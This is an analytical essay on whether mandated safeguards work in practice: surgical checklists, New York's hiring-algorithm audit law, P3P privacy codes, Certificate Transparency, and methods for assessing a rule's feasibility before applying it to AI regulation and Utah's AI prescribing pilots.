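OpenAI gave a fairly candid account of the GPT-4o decision, but only after the public had seen the fault. Much less is public about GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders do not know how far the model fell short, whether OpenAI had fixed the passing score before running the tests, or whether anyone argued for releasing it anyway. They could learn more about how the company handles disagreement if the result was close and managers chose caution than if the model missed a fixed standard by a wide margin, which would be an easy case.

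The known cases are also a poor sample. The public hears about a bad release when users notice the harm, and about a cancelled release when a company or a newspaper discloses it. It rarely hears about a model that only just passed, or a warning that managers overruled without visible consequences. The two decisions therefore cannot show how often OpenAI heeds warnings, and they show nothing about companies that disclose less.

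In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot that could fill some of these gaps. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will examine OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The arrangements cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of findings. To judge a decision like the one on GPT-6.1 Astra, the assessors would need the passing scores set before testing, the results for every candidate model, and a record of who wanted to release the model.

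## What happened when safeguards were made compulsory

When organisations neglect a voluntary safeguard, governments often make it compulsory through a legal mandate. A dominant company can impose something similar by blocking anyone who does not comply. The AI labelling laws that took effect in 2026 are too new to judge, but requirements in surgery, hiring and web browsing have longer records. In several of these cases, organisations could satisfy the rule, or avoid it, without providing the protection it was meant to secure.

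### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidelines for safer surgery, and researchers turned them into a 19-item checklist. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, check that any antibiotics were given in time, and count the sponges. The checklist is also meant to get people talking. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon describes what could go wrong.

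Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested a surgical checklist in eight cities, including Seattle, Toronto, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). They followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

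Each of these hospitals had a local researcher in charge, support from its managers and a full-time data collector with no clinical duties. The researchers told each site where its existing practice was weak, trained the staff and visited in person. The study covered at most four operating rooms per hospital. Even so, staff carried out all six measured safety steps for only 56.7% of patients, up from 34.2% before.

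The results for rich countries were also less certain than the headline figures. At the four hospitals in high-income countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although complications fell significantly. At the other four, it fell from 2.1% to 1.0%.

Health systems began adopting the checklist without waiting for more evidence. The United Kingdom began a national programme within weeks of the study's publication, and almost 6,000 hospitals worldwide were soon using the checklist or had expressed interest in it.

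### Ontario's compulsory reporting

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report how often they used a surgical checklist, and it published the results. It did not require them to use the checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied 101 hospitals, all of which had adopted a checklist by September 2010. For each hospital, they compared three months of operations before adoption with three months afterwards. The study covered more than 215,000 operations.

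After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The difference in deaths, if real, amounts to about 64 fewer deaths in the second period. The odds of death were 9% lower after adoption, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% lower to 3% higher. The data are therefore compatible with a modest benefit or none, but not with the halving of deaths in the eight-hospital study.

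Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with, since about 61% went home the same day and a fifth had eye operations. That explains only part of the disappointing result, because the death rate among patients who stayed in hospital fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was not statistically significant either.

### Whether staff used the checklist or only ticked it

Nearly all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported 99% or 100% compliance in the first half of 2013. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* covers the editorial that Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health wrote to accompany the Ontario study. There are good reasons to share the headline's doubt. Hospitals usually relied on a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, to judge whether the team had completed the checklist. A nurse who recorded a failure would be reporting colleagues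 and lowering the hospital's published score. It's also hard to believe that a whole province achieved nearly perfect use when eight well-supported hospitals completed six basic steps for just over half of their patients.

A simple formula shows why the death rates cannot settle the matter:

overall reduction = share of operations with proper use × reduction where use is proper

Deaths in Ontario fell by about 8% in relative terms. If the checklist prevents a third of deaths when teams use it properly, as the figures from high-income hospitals suggest, an 8% reduction would mean that teams used it properly in about a quarter of operations. But universal use of a checklist that prevents only 8% of deaths would give the same result. The published compliance rates can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, as observations from a sample of operating rooms could have been, because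 the rates were based on completed forms.

*International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist*, a 2023 paper, attributes Ontario's result to a rapid rollout with "little organized implementation". But 97 of the 101 hospitals told Urbach and colleagues that they had used a special intervention or educational programme. Both accounts could be right, since a hospital that gave one lecture could have given the same answer as one that coached its teams for months.

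The eight-hospital study may also have exaggerated the benefit. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the checklist's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time, such as new staff, better equipment or the extra care people take when researchers are watching. Haynes and colleagues found similar results with and without an observer in the room, but they had no comparison hospitals that carried on as usual. The Ontario study had the same basic design, so an unrelated change could have hidden a benefit there. It also measured results only three to six months after adoption, which may be too soon if teams take years to change their habits. If the ministry had drawn lots to decide when each hospital started, the late starters could have served as a comparison group.

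### Better results in Scotland and South Carolina

Scotland's results are better evidence because they cover many years and include a comparison group. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 review, summarises a study by Ramsay and colleagues of hospital admissions from 2000 to 2014, which linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in deaths among surgical patients. The death rate fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before the checklist, 0.069 points a year while hospitals were introducing it, and 0.019 points a year afterwards. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement, so a general change in Scottish hospitals is unlikely to explain the results. Other changes in surgery may have contributed, because the checklist was part of a national safety programme.

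South Carolina took a voluntary approach. *Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists to facilitate teamwork and behavior change* (Berry, Edmondson and colleagues, 2023) describes a twelve-part programme open to every hospital in the state that performed surgery. Each participating hospital formed a leadership team of clinicians and executives. The paper reports a 22% reduction in deaths. Some of that may be because well-run hospitals, which might have improved anyway, are more likely to volunteer for a demanding programme.

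Together, the studies suggest that the checklist saves some lives where a hospital changes how its surgical teams work, though probably fewer than the 2009 figures implied. Compulsory reporting gave Ontario's hospitals a reason to complete the form, but much less reason to change how people spoke to one another during an operation, which no ministry could see from the reported figures.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

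Ontario's hospitals reported that they were complying, but most employers in New York City have published nothing under Local Law 144, which regulates software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. The city passed the law in 2021 and began to enforce it on 5 July 2023, according to the *AEDT FAQ* from its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). Employers that use such software must have it independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

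The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 60 of 200 men (30%) and 45 of 200 women (22.5%), the impact ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.75 complies by publishing it.

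Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, asked 155 students to search for audit reports and notices as a job applicant would. In October and November 2023 the students checked 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. After verifying the findings and contacting the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Eleven employers had published both.

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer might not use a hiring algorithm, might not know about the law or might believe its software is exempt. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have decided not to publish an unfavourable audit. It might have emailed its notices, or posted everything on a page the students never found. Only some of these explanations are lawful, and an outsider cannot tell which one applies. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

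The law's definition of a covered tool causes much of the uncertainty. It covers software only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its decisions. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York. This may have protected applicants from a biased algorithm but left them with human recruiters whose bias nobody measures.

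The sample was mostly companies that recruit Cornell University students, and the law was only a few months old. Later work makes it unlikely that employers just needed more time. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published by early November 2024 and found 116, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500 list of the largest American companies. The city kept no public collection of audits, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which made changes hard to track.

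### Why an employer might prefer to publish nothing

An employer can face a fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Losing a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.75 would help the plaintiffs. A company's lawyers could reasonably decide that breaking the local law is safer than supplying evidence for a federal case.

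The published results fit this explanation. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers with fairer tools may also have been more willing to have them audited. Either way, the published audits probably make hiring software look fairer than it is. Gerchick and colleagues add that many audits lacked data on applicants' race or sex, and that tools which appeared to meet the four-fifths rule could often fail it once the missing applicants were taken into account.

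### The audit of the enforcers

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. But applicants who received no notice might never learn that software had scored their applications, so the employers who ignored the law most completely were the least likely to attract complaints.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that described the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 as "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test complaint calls to the city's hotline were misrouted and never reached the agency. The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

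If these rates applied to real complaints about defective audits, a quarter would reach the agency and its staff would recognise about one problem in 17, so fewer than 2% of complaints would lead to a finding. This estimate is rough because the auditors measured the two steps separately and some of the 17 problems might not be violations. Still, it suggests that larger fines alone would have achieved little.

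The agency's staff skipped the formal workbook for these reviews and did not consult the city's technology office, so this part of the failure was organisational. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training, written procedures and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. There is no evidence yet that more employers are complying.

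Better enforcement would not change which systems the law covers. Wright and colleagues recommend covering any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, whatever the employer says about its use, and requiring employers to file audits in one public collection. An investigator who established that an employer used such a system could then treat a missing audit as a likely violation.

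### P3P and the browser that did not check

Software can check far more organisations than a city agency can, but an automatic check can find only the problems it tests for. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2002, was supposed to spare people from reading privacy policies. Each website would describe its practices in code, and a browser would compare that description with the user's preferences. P3P began as industry self-regulation, although the notes to the World Privacy Forum's *Many Failures* cite a 2002 law and later guidance on machine-readable policies for American government agencies.

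The standard included a compact policy, a string of codes such as "NOI" and "DEM" that summarised how a site used cookies. Cookies are small files that let a site recognise a returning browser. By default, Microsoft's Internet Explorer blocked cookies from outside companies, such as advertisers, unless a compact policy came with them. A site that depended on those cookies therefore had a strong reason to send a compact policy, but much less reason to make it accurate.

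Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and used software to check them for errors. They found invalid, missing or contradictory codes in 11,176 (34%). Internet Explorer checked only for certain unacceptable combinations of codes. It ignored codes it did not recognise and did not check whether required ones were missing, so about 98% of the faulty policies passed its check. Amazon's policy consisted of the meaningless code "AMZN", and Facebook's had been "HONK" in 2009.

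Many administrators had copied their policies. Microsoft suggested an invalid three-code policy on its own support pages to get around a technical problem with cookies, and Leon and colleagues found it on 2,756 sites. A technology blog recommended another string that would get cookies past the browser, and it appeared on 4,360. The second string contained no formal errors, so it is not part of the 34%. Of the 30 sites using it that the researchers examined, 15 had no readable privacy policy, and none of the others had a policy that properly matched the code.

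Some errors were honest mistakes, such as swapping two letters or using a code from an early draft of the standard. Six web domains accounted for nearly 40% of the faulty policies. But only 9.9% of sites with errors published the full P3P policy that the standard required, compared with 26.9% of other sites, which suggests that many of their operators wanted only to pass the browser's check.

People involved with P3P anticipated the problem. In January 2002, Cranor (2002) wrote to the standard's mailing list about a proposal to send a policy that would pass the browser's filter, along with an extra code that the browser would ignore and that in effect meant "just kidding". She called this a clear violation of the specification. IAPP's *Experts say P3P lacks transparency* (2010) still described the loophole more than eight years later.

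A signal of this kind tends to lose its meaning because accuracy takes work and nobody rewards it. An administrator who writes a careful policy gets the same result from the browser as one who pastes a string from a blog. The careful policy also goes out of date when the company changes its practices, with no error message to flag it. Once enough sites have copied the same codes, a user learns little from them about how any particular site behaves.

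Microsoft could have made the browser reject invalid policies, and Leon and colleagues expected that this would reduce errors. It would also have encouraged administrators to copy valid strings. A browser could check whether the codes were in the right form, but somebody had to investigate to find out what a company did with people's data on its own servers. American regulators probably had the authority to punish false policies, but by 2010 they had not used it against machine-readable ones. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, did not appear to be checking the machine-readable policies, since 134 of the 391 certified sites with compact policies had errors in them.

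### A requirement that worked

Certificate Transparency also depends on a browser that blocks whatever fails its test, but has worked much better. A secure website has a digital certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the site's identity. If an authority mistakenly gives an impostor a certificate for a bank's web address, the impostor can pose as the bank, and the bank may never find out. Certificate Transparency addresses this by having certificates recorded in public logs. Anyone can read the logs, and entries can be added but not removed, so the bank can look for certificates it did not request.

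When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp, which the website's visitors receive with the certificate. According to Google's *Certificate Transparency*, the company's Chrome browser began requiring this timestamp for new Symantec certificates in June 2016 and for all new certificates issued after 30 April 2018. If the timestamp is missing, Chrome blocks the connection and shows a full-page warning, as Chromium's *Certificate Transparency* explains. The rule covers publicly trusted authorities but not the private ones that some organisations run for themselves.

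*Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, 2019) measured adoption and errors with data from Chrome and scans of popular websites. Google had phased in the rule because a sudden requirement could have made many sites unreachable. Emily Stark, a Chrome security engineer, said when she presented the study that users had hardly noticed the change and that it had greatly improved security. PortSwigger's *Researchers review CT adoption and pitfalls at this year’s IEEE Symposium* called the project a "rare case study" in deploying a security measure with little disruption.

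Most of these researchers worked at Google, which had imposed the rule, and a smooth rollout does not show that attacks fell. The browser ensures only that a certificate has been logged, so someone still has to read the logs, recognise a suspicious entry and get the certificate withdrawn. Google's *Certificate Transparency in Chrome* also reports "severe breakage" in other applications that used Chrome's list of approved logs without permission, because Google updated the list without taking them into account.

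### What separated success from failure

The table compares what each organisation had to show and who checked it.

| Requirement | Evidence of compliance | Who checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist reporting in Ontario | The hospital's own count of completed checklists | Usually a coordinator at the hospital | Near-perfect reported use, no clear fall in deaths |
| Local Law 144 | Documents on the employer's website | A city agency, mainly after complaints | 18 audits from 391 employers |
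| P3P compact policies | Codes that the website wrote about itself | The browser, for a few combinations only | Errors on a third of sites, nearly all accepted |
| Certificate Transparency | A timestamp signed by a log | The browser, when a user connects | Wide compliance with little disruption |

The cases differ most clearly in who produces the evidence. A website could invent a P3P policy in seconds, but it cannot forge a log's signature, which proves exactly what the rule requires. Ontario's hospitals and New York's employers supplied their own evidence, and the employers could also decide whether they had to supply any. Automation mattered less than the quality of the evidence, since Internet Explorer checked compact policies automatically and still let almost everything through.

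Under Chrome's rule, the consequences also fall on the organisation that made the mistake and can fix it. A certificate authority that forgets to log a certificate soon hears from customers whose sites have stopped working. An employer that publishes no audit may receive no complaints. In Ontario, a hospital that honestly reported poor compliance would have been penalised for it by looking worse than its neighbours.

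These lessons apply only where the required action leaves evidence that a machine can verify. Software can confirm that an AI-generated image carries a valid signature or that an agent's permissions match an approved list, but not that a surgeon listened to a nurse or that a reviewer thought about an alert. Scotland's hospitals did better without machine verification, using the checklist as part of a broader safety programme, and South Carolina's did better without a mandate.

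Four cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, because Certificate Transparency differs from the others in several ways at once. It relies on relatively few specialised organisations to perform a technical task that they can automate, while P3P depended on tens of thousands of website administrators and Local Law 144 on employers with no expertise in algorithms. The results are also not comparable. Urbach and colleagues measured deaths in Ontario, while other researchers counted documents in New York and coding errors on websites, and no equivalent study has measured how many attacks Certificate Transparency's rule prevented. People also tend to study mandates that failed conspicuously or succeeded unusually well, so these four cases are not evidence of how often mandates work.

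## How to assess organisational feasibility before a mandate

New York City twice postponed enforcing its law on hiring algorithms because so many people asked what the required audits had to contain, according to *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024). Legislators can find many such problems before they pass a law by assessing its organisational feasibility, meaning whether the organisations that must carry out its safeguards have the staff, authority, tools and incentives to do so. A useful assessment estimates how much protection the safeguards would give under present conditions and identifies changes that would increase it.

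### Six steps

Suppose a legislature wants to give job applicants rejected by software the right to appeal to a person. Officials could assess the proposal as follows (the figures are invented).

1. List every link and who controls it. The vendor's software has to record that it made the rejection, and the employer has to notify the applicant. The applicant has to appeal, and a recruiter has to re-examine the application and have the authority to reverse the result. If officials cannot name anyone who controls a link, the draft law has a gap.
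2. Write down what each of these people must do, know and pay. If an employer receives 3,000 appeals a year and each takes 20 minutes, it needs 1,000 hours of recruiters' time. The recruiters also need the original application and a manager who accepts that some rejections were wrong.
3. Measure how often each link works now, counting only the cases in which the earlier links worked. Planted test cases are better evidence than employers' own reports, as Ontario's near-perfect checklist figures suggest.
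4. Find the link where the same money would prevent the most harm. Suppose notices reach 90% of wrongly rejected applicants, 10% of those appeal, and recruiters reverse half of the wrongful rejections they review. The duty corrects 45 of every 1,000 wrongful rejections. Training recruiters to reverse 75% would add about 22 corrections, while a simpler appeal form that doubled the appeal rate would add 45. It would also double the recruiters' workload, so officials would have to repeat the second step.
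5. Try the measure in ordinary conditions. The trial should include reluctant employers as well as keen ones, and give them no more help than the law would. Other employers should start later, so that officials have a comparison group.
6. Before the trial begins, set the figure at which the duty should start or change. Here, officials might require 150 corrections per 1,000 wrongful rejections. If they chose the figure afterwards, supporters could pick one that the results already met.

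Some figures will be missing, but officials can often decide without them. If only 10% of wrongly rejected applicants appeal, the duty can correct at most 100 of every 1,000 wrongful rejections, even if recruiters judge every appeal correctly. Officials who want 150 corrections must therefore raise the appeal rate before they spend money on measuring recruiters' judgement.

Guha and colleagues ask whether compliance would reduce the harm at all, a question that should come before all six steps. A right of appeal, for example, would not help people who never applied for a job because an advertising algorithm did not show it to them.

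### Proctor's eight outcomes

Health researchers have developed several tools for studying whether organisations can carry out a treatment or service that works in principle. The most widely used vocabulary comes from Enola Proctor and colleagues, who in 2011 proposed eight "implementation outcomes" that researchers could measure separately from patients' health. *Ten years of implementation outcomes research* (Proctor, Bunger and colleagues, 2023) restates the definitions, which the table applies to the right of appeal.

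| Outcome | Meaning | What officials could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | People find the measure agreeable | Recruiters' and applicants' opinions of it |
| Appropriateness | It seems to fit the setting or problem | Whether recruiters think appeals would catch real mistakes |
| Feasibility | People in that setting can use it successfully | Whether existing staff can keep up with appeals |
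| Adoption | An organisation decides or begins to use it | Share of employers with an appeals process |
| Fidelity | Staff carry it out as intended | Share of appeals in which a recruiter rereads the application |
| Penetration | It reaches the people it is meant for | Share of rejected applicants who receive a notice |
| Cost | What it costs to put into practice | Recruiters' hours per appeal |
| Sustainability | The organisation keeps it going | The same figures two years later |

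The list helps officials notice when a law relies on the wrong measure. An employer could count as an adopter by setting up an appeals process, even if few applicants heard of it and recruiters approved every rejection unread. The chain formula requires figures for behaviour, such as fidelity and penetration. Opinions about acceptability are easier to collect but cannot replace those figures.

Researchers have also favoured the easier measures. Of the 400 studies that Proctor and colleagues reviewed, 52% examined acceptability, 16% penetration and 8% cost. Fewer than one in ten covered the stage when an organisation is still considering whether to adopt something, which is most like an assessment before a mandate. Two-thirds of the studies only observed what happened, and few tested whether better implementation outcomes led to better health. The eight outcomes are a good checklist, but there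 is little evidence that early scores on them predict later results.

### The Feasibility of Intervention Measure

A quicker tool is the Feasibility of Intervention Measure, a questionnaire with four statements. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree that a measure seems implementable, possible, doable and easy to use, and researchers average the ratings. An official could send it to every recruiter in a trial and have the results within days.

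Weiner, Lewis and colleagues (2017) developed a feasibility scale, alongside similar scales for acceptability and appropriateness, in *Psychometric assessment of three newly developed implementation outcome measures*. They first asked 63 researchers and mental health professionals which of 31 statements described each of these three qualities. Then 326 counsellors read a short story about a therapist considering a new treatment and rated how feasible the treatment would seem to that therapist. Some weeks later, half read the same story again and half read its opposite. Ratings stayed fairly stable in the first group and moved in the expected direction in the second.

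These tests show that the scale measures a consistent opinion, but not that the opinion is right, because the therapist was fictional and nobody went on to adopt or abandon the treatment. The project's 2015 plan, *Advancing implementation science through measure development and evaluation*, included a test of whether scores predict later events. Two years later, Weiner and colleagues still described that test as planned.

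The scales are used more widely than the evidence for them justifies. *Blurring the lines*, a 2024 study of the three scales, counted more than 600 citations and noted that researchers have not agreed on a score at which to go ahead. *The California adverse childhood experiences screening roll-out* (2025) reports that users of the scale in a statewide health screening programme also had no cut-off scores available. An average of 4.1 out of 5 should therefore not count as a pass. The scale is more useful for comparisons within a trial. If managers give an appeals process 4.5 and the recruiters who handle the appeals give it 2.5, officials have a good reason to interview the recruiters.

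### Frameworks for finding obstacles

The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research, which Laura Damschroder and colleagues published in 2009, lists many possible causes of success and failure. It covers the new measure, the outside world (such as laws and competitors), conditions inside the organisation, the people involved and how managers introduce the change. Researchers use it mainly to plan interviews and sort the answers, so it can help explain why a link is weak but gives no overall score. An updated version separates anticipated outcomes from actual ones, which officials need to do to avoid treating a forecast as a result.

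Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues designed the NASSS framework in 2017 for health technologies that organisations never adopt, later abandon, or fail to scale up, spread or sustain. Assessors examine seven areas: the illness, the technology, its value to supplier and patient, the people expected to use it, the organisation, the wider political and legal context, and how all of these change over time. They rate each area as simple, complicated (many parts, but predictable) or complex (unpredictable and hard to break into parts). Of the programmes Greenhalgh and colleagues studied, those that were complex in several areas rarely became part of ordinary care.

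That pattern is the closest thing to a prediction in any of these frameworks, and it seems plausible for AI safeguards too. A labelling duty would probably score as complex in at least three areas, because it involves many firms with conflicting interests and technology that changes every few months. But the same programmes helped to shape the framework, so they are not an independent test of it. Two assessors might also disagree about whether an area is complicated or complex.

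### Regulatory impact assessment

Many governments already require regulatory impact assessments, in which officials estimate a proposed rule's costs and benefits and compare them with those of the alternatives. These assessments cover money much better than the health researchers' tools do, but their assumptions about compliance are often weak. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis have advised analysts to assume full compliance as a general rule. On that assumption, an assessment of New York's hiring law would have counted an audit from every employer the law covered.

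Officials could combine the two methods:

expected benefit = benefit with full compliance × share of cases in which every link works

If full compliance would prevent £100 million of harm a year but all the links work together in only 16% of cases, the expected benefit is £16 million a year. A rule that costs £30 million a year would then cost more than the harm it is expected to prevent, even though it would look worthwhile if full compliance were assumed.

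In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared forecasts from impact assessments of American environmental and workplace rules with later results. Officials had overestimated total costs more often than they had underestimated them. This was partly because the rules brought about less change than officials expected, which suggests that the forecasts may have exaggerated the benefits as well.

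### Guha and colleagues on four kinds of AI regulation

The most thorough feasibility study of AI rules is by Guha and colleagues, lawyers and computer scientists mostly at Stanford. They examined four common proposals. They call a rule technically feasible if engineers agree on a way to do what it demands, and institutionally feasible if government agencies have the capacity to write it and put it into effect.

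| Proposal | Technical obstacles | Institutional obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: developers publish information | Developers may be unable to predict a system's effects or explain its outputs | Agencies need expertise to know what to ask for and resources to check the answers |
| Registration: developers file information with the government | Size and computing power are poor guides to risk, and capabilities can grow after release | Agencies may receive too many filings, and companies may evade the criteria |
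| Licensing: developers need permission | A single standard is hard to write for models with many uses, as is a rule for which updates need fresh approval | Agencies need enough staff to approve, monitor and revoke licences |
| Auditing: someone checks a system against requirements | Experts disagree about how to measure qualities such as fairness | No agency was well placed to run audits, and private auditors may depend on the companies they examine |

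Registration requirements look cheap at first because the costs of checking and enforcement come later. Clinical trials are a persuasive example from another field. American law requires trial sponsors to record results in a federal database, with penalties for delay that can reach thousands of dollars a day. Nearly 55% of the trials in one sample broke the reporting rules, and officials avoided punishing anyone.

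Standards for audits can take decades. American agencies began researching automatic fingerprint matching in 1967, but border posts and visa offices did not collect all ten fingerprints from visitors until 2008. A company may spend more than $300,000 a year to have one engineer help write standards, which favours large firms.

Licensing is feasible in at least one narrow field. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, and it has explored approving a plan for future updates together with the device. Guha and colleagues doubt that this approach would transfer easily to general-purpose models, because a regulator can test an X-ray reader on X-rays but cannot test a chatbot on everything people might ask.

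The study by Guha and colleagues defines institutional feasibility in terms of government, so it is less useful to legislators judging whether a hospital or a small software firm could comply. The researchers do note that smaller organisations tend to struggle. When a presidential order required federal agencies to list their uses of AI, large agencies managed it more easily than small ones. An assessment should therefore measure small organisations separately, since an average could hide their difficulties.

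Guha and colleagues recommend that governments begin with reports of harmful events and with outside audits under public supervision, instead of creating a single AI regulator. They argue that event reporting needs limited capacity, but hospitals' experience suggests this is true only of collecting reports. Wei and Heim add that the investigation of AI incidents is still immature.

### What has changed since 2024

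The European Union and California now require disclosure by law, and the difficulty is now carrying out the rules. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) summarised the early findings for policymakers. In September 2026 the institute published recommendations by Rob Reich and Deirdre Mulligan on how California's technology department should implement the state's requirements.

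A broad registration scheme would now be harder to run. Guha and colleagues worried that Hugging Face's 120,000 models could overwhelm a registry, and the site had 1.86 million when Laufer and colleagues collected their data. The European and Californian disclosure laws avoid such numbers by using computing-power thresholds, but Guha and colleagues expected this kind of measure to become outdated as smaller models improved.

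Licensing has lost ground in the United States. According to the Hoover Institution, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary system for leading laboratories to share models with federal evaluators, and specified that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. New York's hiring law has produced some evidence on auditing, most of it discouraging.

### Sandboxes and Utah's prescribing pilots

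A regulatory sandbox lets selected companies try out a product under supervision, usually with some rules relaxed. The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes for AI. A company that follows the regulator's guidance there in good faith avoids administrative fines but remains liable for harm to other people.

Legislators considering a mandate need to test a rule, but most sandboxes test products. Utah's prescribing pilots come closer to doing this than most because their conditions include a human safeguard that is relaxed in stages. The first pilot, with Doctronic, began in early 2026 and covers renewals of about 190 drugs. Margaret Busse, head of the state's Department of Commerce, told Fortune (2026) that she hoped it would show where AI can be used responsibly in low-risk medicine.

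The second pilot allows an AI system from Nolla Health to issue new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

The staging puts the most supervision where least is known, and it costs less as evidence accumulates. How much evidence each stage provides is a matter of arithmetic. If reviewers find no errors in *n* patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about

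3 ÷ n

with 95% confidence. A clean record for 100 patients is compatible with errors in up to 3% of cases, and a clean record for 500 with up to 0.6%. Rare harms can escape entirely. If the system seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients was affected. These numbers may be adequate for acne creams but would be much too small for a drug that can kill.

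The count also assumes that the physicians catch every error. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may simply agree with it, as people using computer aids tend to do. Utah could check for this by asking physicians to prescribe for some patients before seeing the AI's choice.

Two accounts of the Doctronic pilot count the cases physicians review differently, which affects how many they see for each drug. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, says they review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then about 10% at random. If the limit is 250 patients in total, physicians may see an average of little more than one patient per drug before supervision loosens. If it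 is 250 per class, they see far more, including patients on the less common drugs.

Nolla's contract with the state, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), preserves several incentives that a careless sandbox might remove. The company may not disclaim liability in its terms of service for harm caused by the AI's outputs, and patients who suffer physical harm can still sue under laws the agreement does not waive. The company may not sell patients' data, and every party must sign changes to the safety protocol. The company is responsible for monitoring its own system, but auditors vetted by the state can examine anonymised data, so oversight does not depend on the company alone.

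The agreement lasts 12 months from launch, so full results cannot appear before late 2027. Even good results would come from only one company, which asked to take part. A law requiring physician review everywhere would also cover clinics that had not volunteered and might have no physician to spare.

### Audits and randomised trials

Outside audits can provide evidence about unwilling organisations if the auditors have no reason to please them. Guha and colleagues recommend paying auditors from a common fund, restricting what else they may sell to the companies they audit, and creating a public body to oversee them.

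An experiment in India supports this advice and shows how a government can test a rule before extending it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat that already had to undergo pollution audits. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

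The legal duty to have an audit was the same for both groups, so the improvement came from changing who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work. New York could run a similar test with its hiring law by assigning auditors to a randomly selected group of employers. Random assignment works less well when a duty covers only a few large companies, such as four or five social media platforms, because there are too few to divide into comparable groups. A regulator can still randomly choose which files to upload to each platform.

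### A worked example: requiring platforms to show AI labels

Suppose a draft law requires large platforms to adopt a recognised provenance standard and label AI-generated images and videos. Officials can fill in much of the chain using the audits of 2025 and 2026, especially the controlled test and survey of posts by Rijsbosch and colleagues.

| Link | Who controls it | Existing figure | Figure to gather |
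|---|---|---|---|
| The generator marks the file | AI company | 11 of 17 test files had a verifiable C2PA manifest | Each generator's share of the AI content people post |
| The mark survives until upload | Users and the makers of apps, browsers and editing software | None, though tests show that saving, cropping and screenshots can remove it | Share of AI files that arrive with a readable mark |
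| The platform reads the mark and adds a label | Platform | 28 of 38 uploads with a manifest (74%) | Rates by generator and device, and on smaller platforms |
| The label is directly visible | Platform | 60% of labels on Instagram, 82% on YouTube | The same for other platforms |
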